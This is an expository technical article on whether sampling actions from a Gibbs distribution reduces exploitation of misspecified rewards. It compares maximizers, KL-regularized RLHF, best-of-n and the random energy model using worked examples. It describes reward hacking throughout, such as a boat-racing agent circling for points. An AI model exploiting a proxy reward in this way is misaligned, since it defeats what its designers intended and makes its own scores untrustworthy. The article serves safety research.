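# Does sampling actions from a Gibbs distribution reduce the exploitation of misspecified rewards?

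## Sampling agents, maximizing agents and misspecified rewards

Artificial agents commonly choose what to do by scoring their options. A maximizing agent takes the option with the highest score. A sampling agent draws an option at random from a Gibbs distribution, also called a Boltzmann distribution, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its score.

The difference between the two kinds of agent matters for AI safety because designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so the score they supply is usually wrong somewhere. An agent that searches hard for high scores may find actions that the score overrates. Some researchers expect a sampling agent to choose such actions less often. Others answer that a sampling agent also favors them, because the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its score.

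### Proxy reward, true utility and exploits

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts a case that Clark and Amodei reported in 2016. A program steering a boat in a racing video game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The program is the agent, and the game's points are the *proxy reward*, the score that the agent receives. The *true utility*, which the agent cannot observe directly, is what the designers want, here a well-run race. Circling is an *exploit*, an action with high proxy reward and low true utility.

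Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true utility rank any pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, every proxy is hackable unless the proxy or the true utility is constant, or both rank all policies the same way. So randomness cannot make an imperfect proxy safe in this strict sense, but how much probability a sampling agent puts on exploits remains open.

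### Selecting noise, and leaving the familiar range

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this, two of which require only selection on an imperfect proxy.

The milder one, regressional Goodhart, arises when the proxy equals the true utility plus a random error. Choosing the option with the highest proxy value then selects partly for utility and partly for lucky error, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its proxy value suggests. If utility and error follow normal distributions of equal spread, an option whose proxy value is 4 above average has an expected true utility only 2 above average. That is still higher than the expected utility of an option whose proxy value is 3 above average.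 *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and points to the statistical remedy of shrinking each proxy value towards what is typical.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a proxy that tracks true utility on ordinary actions stops tracking it at extreme scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The designers may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are tiny in the observed range but large outside it. Or the relationship between the proxy and true utility may change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so its readings then relate differently to the damage. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between extremal and regressional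 Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and warns that there may be no sign of the problem while optimization is weak.

The boat's circling looks like extremal Goodhart. Among boats that are racing, more points plausibly go with better racing, but the highest totals come from a boat that has stopped racing. In the normal-noise model, harder selection always brings more true utility, though less than the readings indicate, so a maximizer is the right agent to build. A randomizing agent could have an advantage under extremal Goodhart, because milder selection can yield more true utility than harder selection.

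### The Gibbs distribution

A sampling agent of the kind at issue here chooses action a with probability

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(β r(a)) / Z

An action a may be a single move or an entire written answer, and r(a) is its proxy reward. The *base distribution* π₀ is the distribution over actions before the reward is applied. For a language model, it is usually the output distribution of the pretrained network. If there is no natural choice, it is uniform. The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities. Dividing by Z, the sum of π₀(a) exp(β r(a)) over all actions, makes the probabilities add up to one.

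In physics terms, an action's energy is the negative of its reward, so high-reward actions have low energy. At high temperature (small β), the agent samples actions across the whole range of energies. As the temperature falls, its choices concentrate on the actions with the lowest energy. An exploit is a very low-energy action that the designers did not mean to reward so highly.

At β = 0, the exponential factor equals 1 for every action, so the agent follows the base distribution. As β goes to infinity, the agent becomes a maximizer. *DO-IQS* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from decisions about when to stop, includes a short proof for equal base probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of β times the highest reward leaves every other action with a factor exp(−β × its shortfall from that reward), which vanishes as β grows. An action with zero base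 probability keeps zero probability at every β, however high its reward.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another makes Z drop out:

π(a) / π(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp(β (r(a) − r(b)))

For a given β, the odds between an exploit and an ordinary action therefore depend only on their base probabilities and the gap in reward, not on any other action. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the Gibbs form from axioms that include a version of this independence, and shows that Thompson sampling, another randomized rule, violates it. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

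A small example with invented numbers shows the formula at work. The boat has three options. An ordinary lap has base probability 0.900 and proxy reward 1, a fast lap 0.099 and 2, and circling for power-ups 0.001 and 5. The true utilities are 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1 the weights are

- ordinary lap: 0.900 × e¹ = 2.446
- fast lap: 0.099 × e² = 0.732
- circling: 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148

They sum to Z = 3.326, and dividing each weight by Z gives the β = 1 column below.

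| | β = 0 (base) | β = 1 | β = 2 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lap | 0.900 | 0.735 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Fast lap | 0.099 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Circling | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.646 | 1 |
| Mean proxy reward | 1.10 | 1.40 | 3.74 | 5 |
| Mean true utility | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0 |

A little reward-seeking raises true utility from 1.10 to 1.18, because the fast lap adds more utility than circling removes. At β = 2, the agent mostly chooses the exploit. The mean proxy reward rises throughout, so the exploit can't be detected from the agent's own score.

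### What the Gibbs distribution maximizes

The Gibbs form is also the answer to an optimization problem, and that is how it enters the training of language models. The problem needs a measure of how far an agent has moved from its base distribution. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler):

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum is over all actions, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If an agent puts all its probability on an action with base probability 0.001, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

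Now let an agent choose its whole distribution π so as to maximize expected reward minus a charge for moving:

J(π) = E[r(a)] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀)

Write π* for the Gibbs distribution. Taking logarithms of its formula and rearranging gives r(a) = (1/β) [log π*(a) − log π₀(a) + log Z]. Put this in place of r(a) in J, and the terms in log π₀ cancel:

J(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*, so the Gibbs distribution is the unique maximizer of J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states. In the boat example at β = 1, the Gibbs sampler has an expected reward of 1.398 and a penalty of 0.196 for moving away from the base, so J = 1.202. Staying at the base gives J = 1.103. Always circling has a reward of 5 and a penalty of 6.908, so J = −1.908.

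Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, uses this objective. Human annotators compare texts, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) concluded that such training aims at a Gibbs sampler whose temperature is the coefficient on the penalty. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(β r) as the strength of the evidence that a text is good. On this reading, an exploit is false evidence, and the update gives it full weight.

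Korbak and colleagues value the penalty more for keeping a language model's text varied than for preventing exploits. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, and they object to that collapse even when the reward is correct. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the penalty's main purpose is to keep the model near texts on which the reward model's errors are small. The mathematics is the same for both purposes, but only the second makes the sampler a safety measure.

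Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between having a bad target distribution and failing to match the target in training. A network with a fixed architecture generally cannot represent the target exactly. A guarantee about the Gibbs distribution applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model matches that distribution.

### Where sampling agents occur

In reinforcement learning, the Gibbs rule is an old method of exploration. The agent estimates the long-run reward of each action and samples actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the estimate. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes this scheme as the basis of many algorithms. A known weakness is that it ignores how uncertain each estimate is, so an action with a high estimate based on little evidence is as likely to be chosen as one with the same estimate based on strong evidence. When actions vary continuously,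 as with the torque on a joint, the normalizing constant Z becomes an integral that is hard to compute, and practitioners often use a bell curve in place of the true Gibbs distribution.

Some robot controllers learn to assign an energy to every possible movement, with low energy for movements like those in human demonstrations. They then act by sampling a low-energy movement, for instance with Langevin sampling, which takes random steps that tend to lower the energy. The energy measures how closely a movement resembles the demonstrations, which may not match how well it accomplishes the task.

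Language models also sample at a temperature. The network assigns a number to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one with probability proportional to the exponential of that number divided by the temperature. This temperature differs from the β of a Gibbs distribution over whole answers because the numbers are not rewards and it applies to one token at a time. But if a trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(β r(a)), lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole answers to T < 1 raises this product to the power 1/T, which strengthens the influence of both the base model π₀ and the reward r.

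A program can also sample whole answers from the Gibbs distribution without training the model further. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) repeatedly cut an answer at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. They accept each new version with a probability that depends on the change in reward and in length.

### The dispute over sampling

The results in the table above match one side of the dispute at β = 1 and the other side at β = 2.

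The argument for sampling is that extreme actions are rare. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a lay introduction on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an agent asked for as many digits of pi as possible within a year. A person would do something reasonable, whereas a maximizer might take over another supercomputer. An agent that picks at random among many decent plans would very probably pick a mild one. *Embedded Agency* compares the plans to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. Both texts make this argument for quantilizers, which draw from the top fraction of the base distribution, but a Gibbs sampler at small β also stays close to its base.

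Faria and Smith compare their sampler with best-of-n, a common alternative that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Under strong assumptions, including bell-shaped rewards, they show that best-of-n behaves roughly like sampling from a Gibbs distribution whose β grows with n. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 2.4 at n = 100 and 3.7 at n = 10,000. More computation therefore makes best-of-n favor high-reward answers more strongly, while it only brings their sampler closer to a fixed target distribution.

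Sceptics start from the fact that a Gibbs distribution weights actions by the exponential of their reward. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, shows that a KL penalty and a quantilizer belong to one family of penalties, and that only the quantilizer avoids giving any action a much higher probability than the base distribution does. In the boat example, the Gibbs sampler multiplies the chance of circling by 45 at β = 1 and by 646 at β = 2. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution (its extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows), some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, and may deliver no more true utility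 than it does. The same paper also supports the case for Gibbs sampling, by showing that loosening the penalty raises true utility without bound when error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit.

How rarely an agent draws a dangerous plan depends on the base distribution. One reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a very capable system could generate thousands of trivial variants of a single dangerous plan, so that a random draw would often select one. Another replied that the draws come from a learned model of what trusted people do, and the agent cannot add variants to it. This reply holds only if the model is accurate and those people seldom do dangerous things.

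People also disagree about whether an agent should randomize at all. In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, one commenter argued that the best action is not a random one, and that designers should capture what they care about in the reward and then optimize it. Another replied that this assumes people will learn to give good feedback on very complex tasks. Anyone who doubts that people will ever learn this has a reason to keep the agent close to existing data.

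## How temperature shifts probability from ordinary actions to exploits

The boat's chance of circling rose from 4.5% at β = 1 to 64.6% at β = 2. The β at which such a jump occurs depends on how much more reward the exploit earns than ordinary actions, and how much more base probability the ordinary actions have. At a higher temperature (lower β), the exploit needs a larger reward advantage to overcome its lower base probability.

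### One exploit among a million ordinary actions

Suppose N ordinary actions all have the same proxy reward, a single exploit has a reward higher by Δ, and the base distribution is uniform. The shared part of the reward cancels from the Gibbs formula. Each ordinary action then has weight 1 and the exploit has weight exp(βΔ), so

P(exploit) = exp(βΔ) / (exp(βΔ) + N)

A maximizer always takes the exploit, however small Δ or large N is, while a Gibbs sampler takes it half the time when βΔ = ln N. For N = 1,000,000, the table shows the probability of taking an exploit when there is only one and when there are 1,000 versions with the same reward.

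| βΔ | One exploit | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 12.9% |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| 13.8 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 18 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |

The logarithm of the exploit's odds is βΔ − ln N. Raising the exploit's probability from 1% to 99% therefore takes an increase of 9.2 in βΔ, whatever N is. With a million ordinary actions, βΔ must rise from 9.2 to 18.4, so β has to double. With 10¹⁰⁰ ordinary actions, which is still far fewer than the possible texts of a hundred words, βΔ must rise from about 226 to 235, so β has to increase by only 4%. In a large action space, a small percentage increase in β can therefore take the sampler from almost perfectly safe to almost as bad as a maximizer. A designer who knows neither Δ nor N cannot tell whether a given β is safe.

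With k versions of the exploit, the midpoint falls to ln(N/k). A thousand versions lower it from 13.8 to 6.9 and, at βΔ = 10, raise the risk from 2.2% to 95.7%. The worry about thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous plan therefore applies under a uniform base distribution, where each variant adds weight, but not under a fixed model of what people write, where the variants only divide the plan's base probability. In general, the midpoint is at βΔ = ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the total base probability of all versions.

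In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the same ratio of two Gibbs probabilities to image generators. When they rewarded a generator for legible lettering, ordinary reinforcement learning produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. They point out that if two images are equally likely under the base model, the one with the higher proxy reward becomes more common, even if it is the worse image. They also describe the opposite failure, in which two images have equal reward but one stays rare because it is very rare under the base model. The formula doesn't include true utility, so a low base probability suppresses an excellent new action just as much as it suppresses an exploit.

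Designers can change the weight of the base distribution by raising it to a power α before applying the reward, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) does. The probability of an action is then proportional to π₀(a)^α exp(β r(a)). In the boat example at β = 2, setting α = 2 cuts the chance of circling from 64.6% to 0.3%, but it also cuts the chance of the fast lap from 15.9% to 8.2%, below its base probability. It would not change the probabilities in the example with a million actions, because the exploit has the same base probability as any ordinary action and is outweighed only by their number.

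### Broad exploits and sharp exploits

Some exploits are broad, meaning many actions achieve them, as when a boat circles for power-ups along any of countless slightly different paths. Others are sharp, such as a scoring bug that needs one exact sequence of steering commands. We can compare the two kinds by keeping the million ordinary actions at reward 0 and adding a broad exploit of 1,000 actions with reward 10 each and a sharp exploit of a single action with reward 12.

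| β | Ordinary actions | Broad exploit | Sharp exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 12.9% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| 3.5 | under 0.1% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The maximizer always takes the sharp exploit, because its reward is 12 and the broad exploit's is 10. The sampler gives a group of k actions with equal reward r the same weight as one action with reward r + (ln k)/β. The bonus for breadth, (ln k)/β, shrinks as the temperature falls and β rises, so the sharp exploit becomes more likely than the broad one once β exceeds (ln 1000)/2, or about 3.5.

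When actions are continuous, a Gibbs sampler favors wide reward peaks over narrow ones of the same height, and this preference grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If two peaks have the same height and shape, but one is twice as wide in each of 20 dimensions, the wider peak has 2²⁰ times the volume and is sampled about a million times as often. The narrow peak's reward would have to be higher by 13.9/β for it to be sampled equally often.

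A Gibbs sampler can miss an isolated error in the reward that a thorough maximizer would find, because few actions exploit it. This helps if most of the reward model's errors are this narrow, but not if the model overrates a whole style of behavior, such as circling, because many actions then earn the inflated reward.

### When rewards vary: the random energy model

Ordinary actions seldom have identical rewards. Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, solved a case in which they all differ. To model a disordered magnet simply, Derrida gave each of its 2^N configurations an independent random energy from a normal distribution. The configurations correspond to M equally likely actions, whose rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

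The solution compares how many actions have a given reward with how strongly the sampler weights them. Apart from a factor that varies slowly, the number of actions with reward near r is

n(r) ≈ M exp(−r² / 2σ²)

This falls below one at r = σ√(2 ln M), so there are almost never any actions much above that point. The total weight that the sampler puts on rewards near r is the number of actions times the Gibbs factor:

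n(r) exp(βr) ≈ exp(ln M − r²/2σ² + βr)

A small step up in reward gains β per unit in the exponent and loses r/σ², because higher rewards are rarer. Gain and loss balance at r = βσ², and there the weight is greatest. A sampler at inverse temperature β thus mostly draws actions with rewards near βσ², as long as actions with such rewards exist. They exist only while βσ² is below σ√(2 ln M), which gives the threshold

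β_c = √(2 ln M) / σ

For M = 1,000,000, ln M is 13.8 and β_c is 5.26/σ. Below the threshold, the probability is spread over roughly M exp(−β²σ²/2) actions (the exponential of the distribution's entropy), and the rewards of the actions drawn form a bell curve of unchanged width around βσ². With σ = 1 this gives:

| β | Mean reward | Effective number of actions | Draws with reward above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
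| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1 | 607,000 | 0.13% |
| 2 | 2 | 135,000 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 11,000 | 16% |

About 32 of the million actions have rewards above 4. Suppose the proxy tracks true utility up to that level and these 32 are all exploits. At β = 1, the sampler's average reward rises by one standard deviation, and it picks an exploit about once in 740 draws. At β = 3, it picks one about once in six draws.

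Above the threshold β_c, there are no more actions at βσ² for the sampler to move to, so most of the probability concentrates on the few highest-reward actions, and many others share the rest in tiny amounts. Physicists call this condensation or freezing. In Derrida's solution, the energy stops depending on temperature at that point, so further cooling doesn't increase the reward. Malatesta (2025), in *The Random Energy Model*, measures the concentration by the chance that two independent draws give the same action. For very large M, this chance is zero below the threshold and 1 − β_c/β above it, so at twice the threshold two draws match half the time. If the highest-reward actions are exploits, a condensed sampler only randomizes which exploit it takes.

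The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many actions. With a million actions, the change is gradual, and the formula somewhat overestimates the highest reward, giving 5.26σ when the best of a million normal draws is typically about 4.8σ. Assuming independent rewards is a stronger simplification. Derrida needed independence for an exact solution and called it a crude approximation, since similar configurations normally have similar energies. Still, the model's estimates of the lowest energy came within 10% of the true values for disordered magnets with short-range interactions, and Malatesta notes that probabilities condense in the same pattern in some models with correlated energies. The model leaves out broad exploits, because with independent rewards the neighbors of a high-reward action are no better than average.

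The threshold also depends on the assumption of a bell curve. *Exponential Random Energy Model* (Jana, 2005) replaced the bell curve with a double exponential distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|r|), and found the transition at β = 1. That value does not rise with the number of actions, so having more ordinary actions no longer lets the designers run the agent at a lower temperature. Heavy-tailed error makes the problem worse.

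An extreme exploit can take over well before the ordinary actions condense. Add to the million normally distributed rewards one exploit with reward R far above the rest. The ordinary actions have a combined weight of about M exp(β²σ²/2), so the exploit draws level when

βR = ln M + β²σ²/2

For R = 8σ, the exploit becomes as likely as all the ordinary actions combined at β = 1.97/σ. If proxy reward is accurate for every ordinary action, and the exploit is worth no more than an average action, the best choice is β = 1.6/σ, which yields a mean true utility 1.45σ above average. For R = 20σ, the exploit reaches the same share of the probability at β = 0.70/σ, and the best choice, β = 0.58/σ, yields a mean only 0.53σ above average. Some of the million actions are worth more than 4σ, but any β high enough to make the sampler favor actions near that value also gives the exploit most of the probability.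 The designers also need a rough idea of R to choose β, which they don't have for an exploit they haven't found.

### Best-of-n gets colder as n grows

Best-of-n has no temperature setting. Its pressure comes from the number of draws, and Faria and Smith convert that number into an effective β in three steps:

1. If rewards under the base model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of n draws is typically about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, less a correction that matters at ordinary values of n.
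2. A Gibbs sampler acting on the same bell curve produces rewards centered βσ² above the mean.
3. Setting the two equal gives β ≈ √(2 ln n)/σ, again less the correction.

This is the random energy model's threshold formula with n in place of M. The similarity is expected because the best of M draws from M actions is close to the maximum. Without the correction, the formula gives 3.0/σ for n = 100 and 4.3/σ for n = 10,000. The correction lowers these to the 2.4/σ and 3.7/σ quoted earlier.

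The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same reward and that rewards form a mixture of two bell curves, one of which dominates at high rewards. Faria and Smith support the second assumption with histograms of 1,024 answers to each of nine mathematics questions. They also report that the conversion matches the typical reward but not the spread. The standard deviation of the Gibbs sampler's rewards stays at σ for every β, while that of best-of-n shrinks as n grows, to about 0.43σ at n = 100. This difference matters for exploits, because best-of-100 returns a reward above 4σ about once in 300 tries, and the Gibbs sampler with the matching β about once in 20.

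The reason is that best-of-n responds to rank and not to the size of the reward. Let F(r) be the share of the base distribution with reward at most r. An answer with reward r wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its base probability by

n F(r)^(n−1) = n exp((n − 1) ln F(r))

This has the Gibbs form, but with ln F(r) as the reward and n − 1 as the inverse temperature. Since F(r) is at most 1, the factor is at most n, however high an exploit scores. In the example of a million actions with one exploit at 8σ, best-of-100 can choose the exploit only if it is among the 100 draws, which happens about once in 10,000 tries. A Gibbs sampler at the supposedly equivalent β of 2.4/σ chooses it 91% of the time. The conversion works well for the bulk of the rewards but fails for exploits.

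*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a single choice among answers with distinct rewards, the two methods agree exactly only if F(r) = exp(c(r − b)) up to a ceiling b, for some constant c. The logarithm of the rank is then linear in the reward, and the effective β is c(n − 1), which grows linearly with n, whereas under a bell curve it grows only as the square root of ln n. The rate at which more draws lower the effective temperature of best-of-n therefore depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution.

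Best-of-n and Gibbs sampling also become more similar for very long texts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved this for texts whose tokens are independent and whose rewards add up token by token, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended it to texts in which each token depends on those just before it. But the proofs let n grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 200 tokens needs e²⁰ draws, or about 485 million. The proofs also show only that the KL divergence per token goes to zero, so the difference over the whole text can still be large. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that best-of-n need not resemble the Gibbs distribution at ordinary values of n. Experiments can still give similar curves for both. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gain in a trusted "gold" reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the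 number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whether the answers came from best-of-n or from exponential weighting.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base

Researchers often compare optimization methods by their KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n sampling multiplies each answer's probability by n F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of answers that score lower. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln F over the winning answers. Since ln F averages −1/n over them, the divergence is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. When rewards are normally distributed, a Gibbs sampler has a divergence of β²σ²/2, which is 2.8 nats at the β that gives a typical reward similar to that of n = 100. The Gibbs sampler diverges less but draws answers with the very highest rewards far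 more often, so a low KL divergence is a poor guide to how often an agent picks exploits.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers had assumed it was exact. In the paper's counterexample, there are two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always picks the better answer, so the true divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is common for long texts.

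The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so optimizing strongly with best-of-n takes many samples. In a post on Goodhart's law from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence. The cost of computation has therefore kept best-of-n at the equivalent of a fairly high temperature in practice, but cheaper computation would remove this limit even if no one intended it.

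### A fixed target can be worse than no convergence

More computation does not lower the temperature of a sampler with a fixed β. Soft best-of-n, for example, draws n candidates, as best-of-n does, but then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β r). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's output distribution approaches the Gibbs distribution as n grows, with a KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats with about 3,700 draws at β = 5, but a colder target of β = 10 needs about 550,000 for the same guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead approximates the Gibbs distribution by choosing the number of draws at random from a Poisson distribution and keeping the highest-scoring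 one.

In the earlier example of one exploit among a million ordinary actions, with βΔ = 10, best-of-n is almost certain to return the exploit after 10 million draws. Soft best-of-n returns it about 2.2% of the time, and more draws don't change that figure. Faria and Smith claim this advantage for sampling from a fixed target, and in their experiments best-of-n did get worse with more computation.

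At βΔ = 18, the fixed target distribution gives the exploit a probability of 98.5%. Soft best-of-n with 1,000 draws returns the exploit only about 0.1% of the time, because the exploit is rarely among the draws. With 10 million draws, the rate approaches 98.5%. The agent with 1,000 draws is safe only because it has not reached its target distribution, so more computation makes it worse, as it does for best-of-n. Holding β fixed therefore protects an agent from extra computation only if β is low enough.

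### Reward scale and temperature

Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change a Gibbs sampler's action probabilities, but multiplying all rewards by a constant above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. This is why every threshold above depends on β through a product, either βΔ or βσ.

A team can therefore lower the effective temperature by accident. Suppose it samples at βΔ = 9 from a million ordinary actions and one exploit, which gives the exploit a 0.8% chance of being chosen. The team then retrains the reward model, and the new one ranks every action as before but spreads its scores twice as widely. β is unchanged, but βΔ doubles to 18 and the exploit's chance rises to 98.5%. Best-of-n would behave as before, because stretching the scores does not change which draw scores highest.

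The spread of reward scores can also differ between prompts, and σ in Faria and Smith's formula is specific to each prompt. A single β for all prompts therefore acts like a high temperature where the reward model gives every answer a similar score, and like a low temperature where its scores vary widely. If the scores vary widely because the reward model is erratic on that prompt, the sampler optimizes hardest where the reward is least reliable.

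One remedy is to measure pressure in standard deviations of the reward, as βσ. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use this scale to predict the gain in true utility from a small amount of optimization. For small βσ, the gain is approximately the product of βσ, the correlation between proxy and true utility, and the standard deviation of true utility. A second term, which depends on the quality of the items far from the average score, indicates whether the gain is already leveling off. The researchers estimated both terms from items that several people had rated, and the two together predicted the gains on other items better than the first term alone.

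Their tests went up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a βσ of about 0.45. In the model with a million actions and an exploit at 8σ, the exploit's probability at that setting is about 1 in 30,000. It rises above one half near βσ = 2. Ratings of a few hundred ordinary items would almost certainly contain no sign of the exploit.

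## How the distribution of reward errors decides the outcome

The examples so far added an exploit to a set of actions whose rewards were otherwise accurate. Real reward models are somewhat wrong about every action. Write the proxy reward as

r(a) = V(a) + X(a)

where V is the true utility and X is the error. Two properties of the error largely settle how V changes as β rises. One is how quickly its extreme values thin out, and the other is whether it is related to V. The overall size of the error matters much less.

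### Independent errors

Suppose the true utility V and the error X are independent under the base distribution. The Gibbs factor splits into exp(βV) · exp(βX), so the sampler reweights V exactly as it would with a perfect reward, and reweights X separately.

As in the random energy model, the Gibbs factor moves the mean of a normal distribution by β times its variance. If true utility V and error X are normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and σ², their means become β and βσ². With σ = 2, a sampler at β = 2 has a mean true utility of 2 and a mean error of 8. True utility makes up one fifth of the gain in proxy reward at every β, so it keeps rising as β increases. This is regressional Goodhart, and it gives no reason to keep β low. The error does increase the KL divergence needed to reach a given true utility. The divergence is β²(1 + σ²)/2, or 10 nats at β = 2, and with a perfect proxy 10 nats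 would give a mean true utility of 4.5 instead of 2.

If the error is Laplace instead of normal, its density falls off as exp(−|x|/b). Multiplying by exp(βx) gives exp(−(1/b − β)x) for positive x. At β = 1/b this stops decreasing as x grows, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite and no Gibbs distribution exists. With b = √2, the Laplace error has the same variance as the normal error, 4, and the limit is β ≈ 0.707.

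| β | Mean true utility | Mean normal error | KL, normal | Mean Laplace error | KL, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 140 | 94 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10 | none exists | none exists |

Near the limit, almost all further gains in score come from error, and true utility never exceeds 0.707. On a finite set of actions, Z is always finite, so a sampler colder than this limit concentrates on the few actions with the highest scores. These actions have an average true utility of about 1/b, so further cooling neither raises nor lowers true utility.

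With heavy-tailed error, exp(βx) grows faster than the tail shrinks at every positive β, so no Gibbs distribution exists on an unlimited set of actions. On a finite set, the actions with the largest errors dominate even at small β. Suppose the errors of a million actions follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with variance 3 whose tail probability falls only as the inverse cube of the distance from the center. The largest error is typically about 100, and the action with that error outweighs all the others combined at β = 0.13. As β increases, mean true utility reaches a peak value of about 0.1 and then falls back to roughly 0, the average of the base distribution. With normal errors of the same variance, the top-scoring action of the million would have an average true utility of about 2.4.

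### What a high score reveals

The three cases differ because a very high score can come from high utility or from a large error, and the tail of the error distribution determines which is more likely. Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³. A score above 1,000 requires an error above 1,000 if the utility V is 0, or above 999 if V is 1. Errors above 999 are only 0.3% more common than errors above 1,000, so the score provides almost no evidence about V. If the errors were normally distributed, the same score would be overwhelming evidence that V = 1.

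*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this in a theorem for true utility V that is bounded and independent of the error. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. Among actions with extreme scores, V is distributed as if the base distribution had been reweighted by exp(λV), so λ acts as an inverse temperature set by the error. It is infinite for normal errors, 1/b for Laplace errors with scale b, and zero for heavy-tailed errors. As n grows, the average true utility of best-of-n therefore approaches the maximum under normal errors, levels off below it under Laplace errors, and returns to the base average under heavy-tailed errors.

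The return can be too slow to notice. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found a clear downturn in true utility for every t-distribution they tried with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With thirty degrees of freedom, the error is also heavy-tailed in theory, but true utility was still rising at 512 draws.

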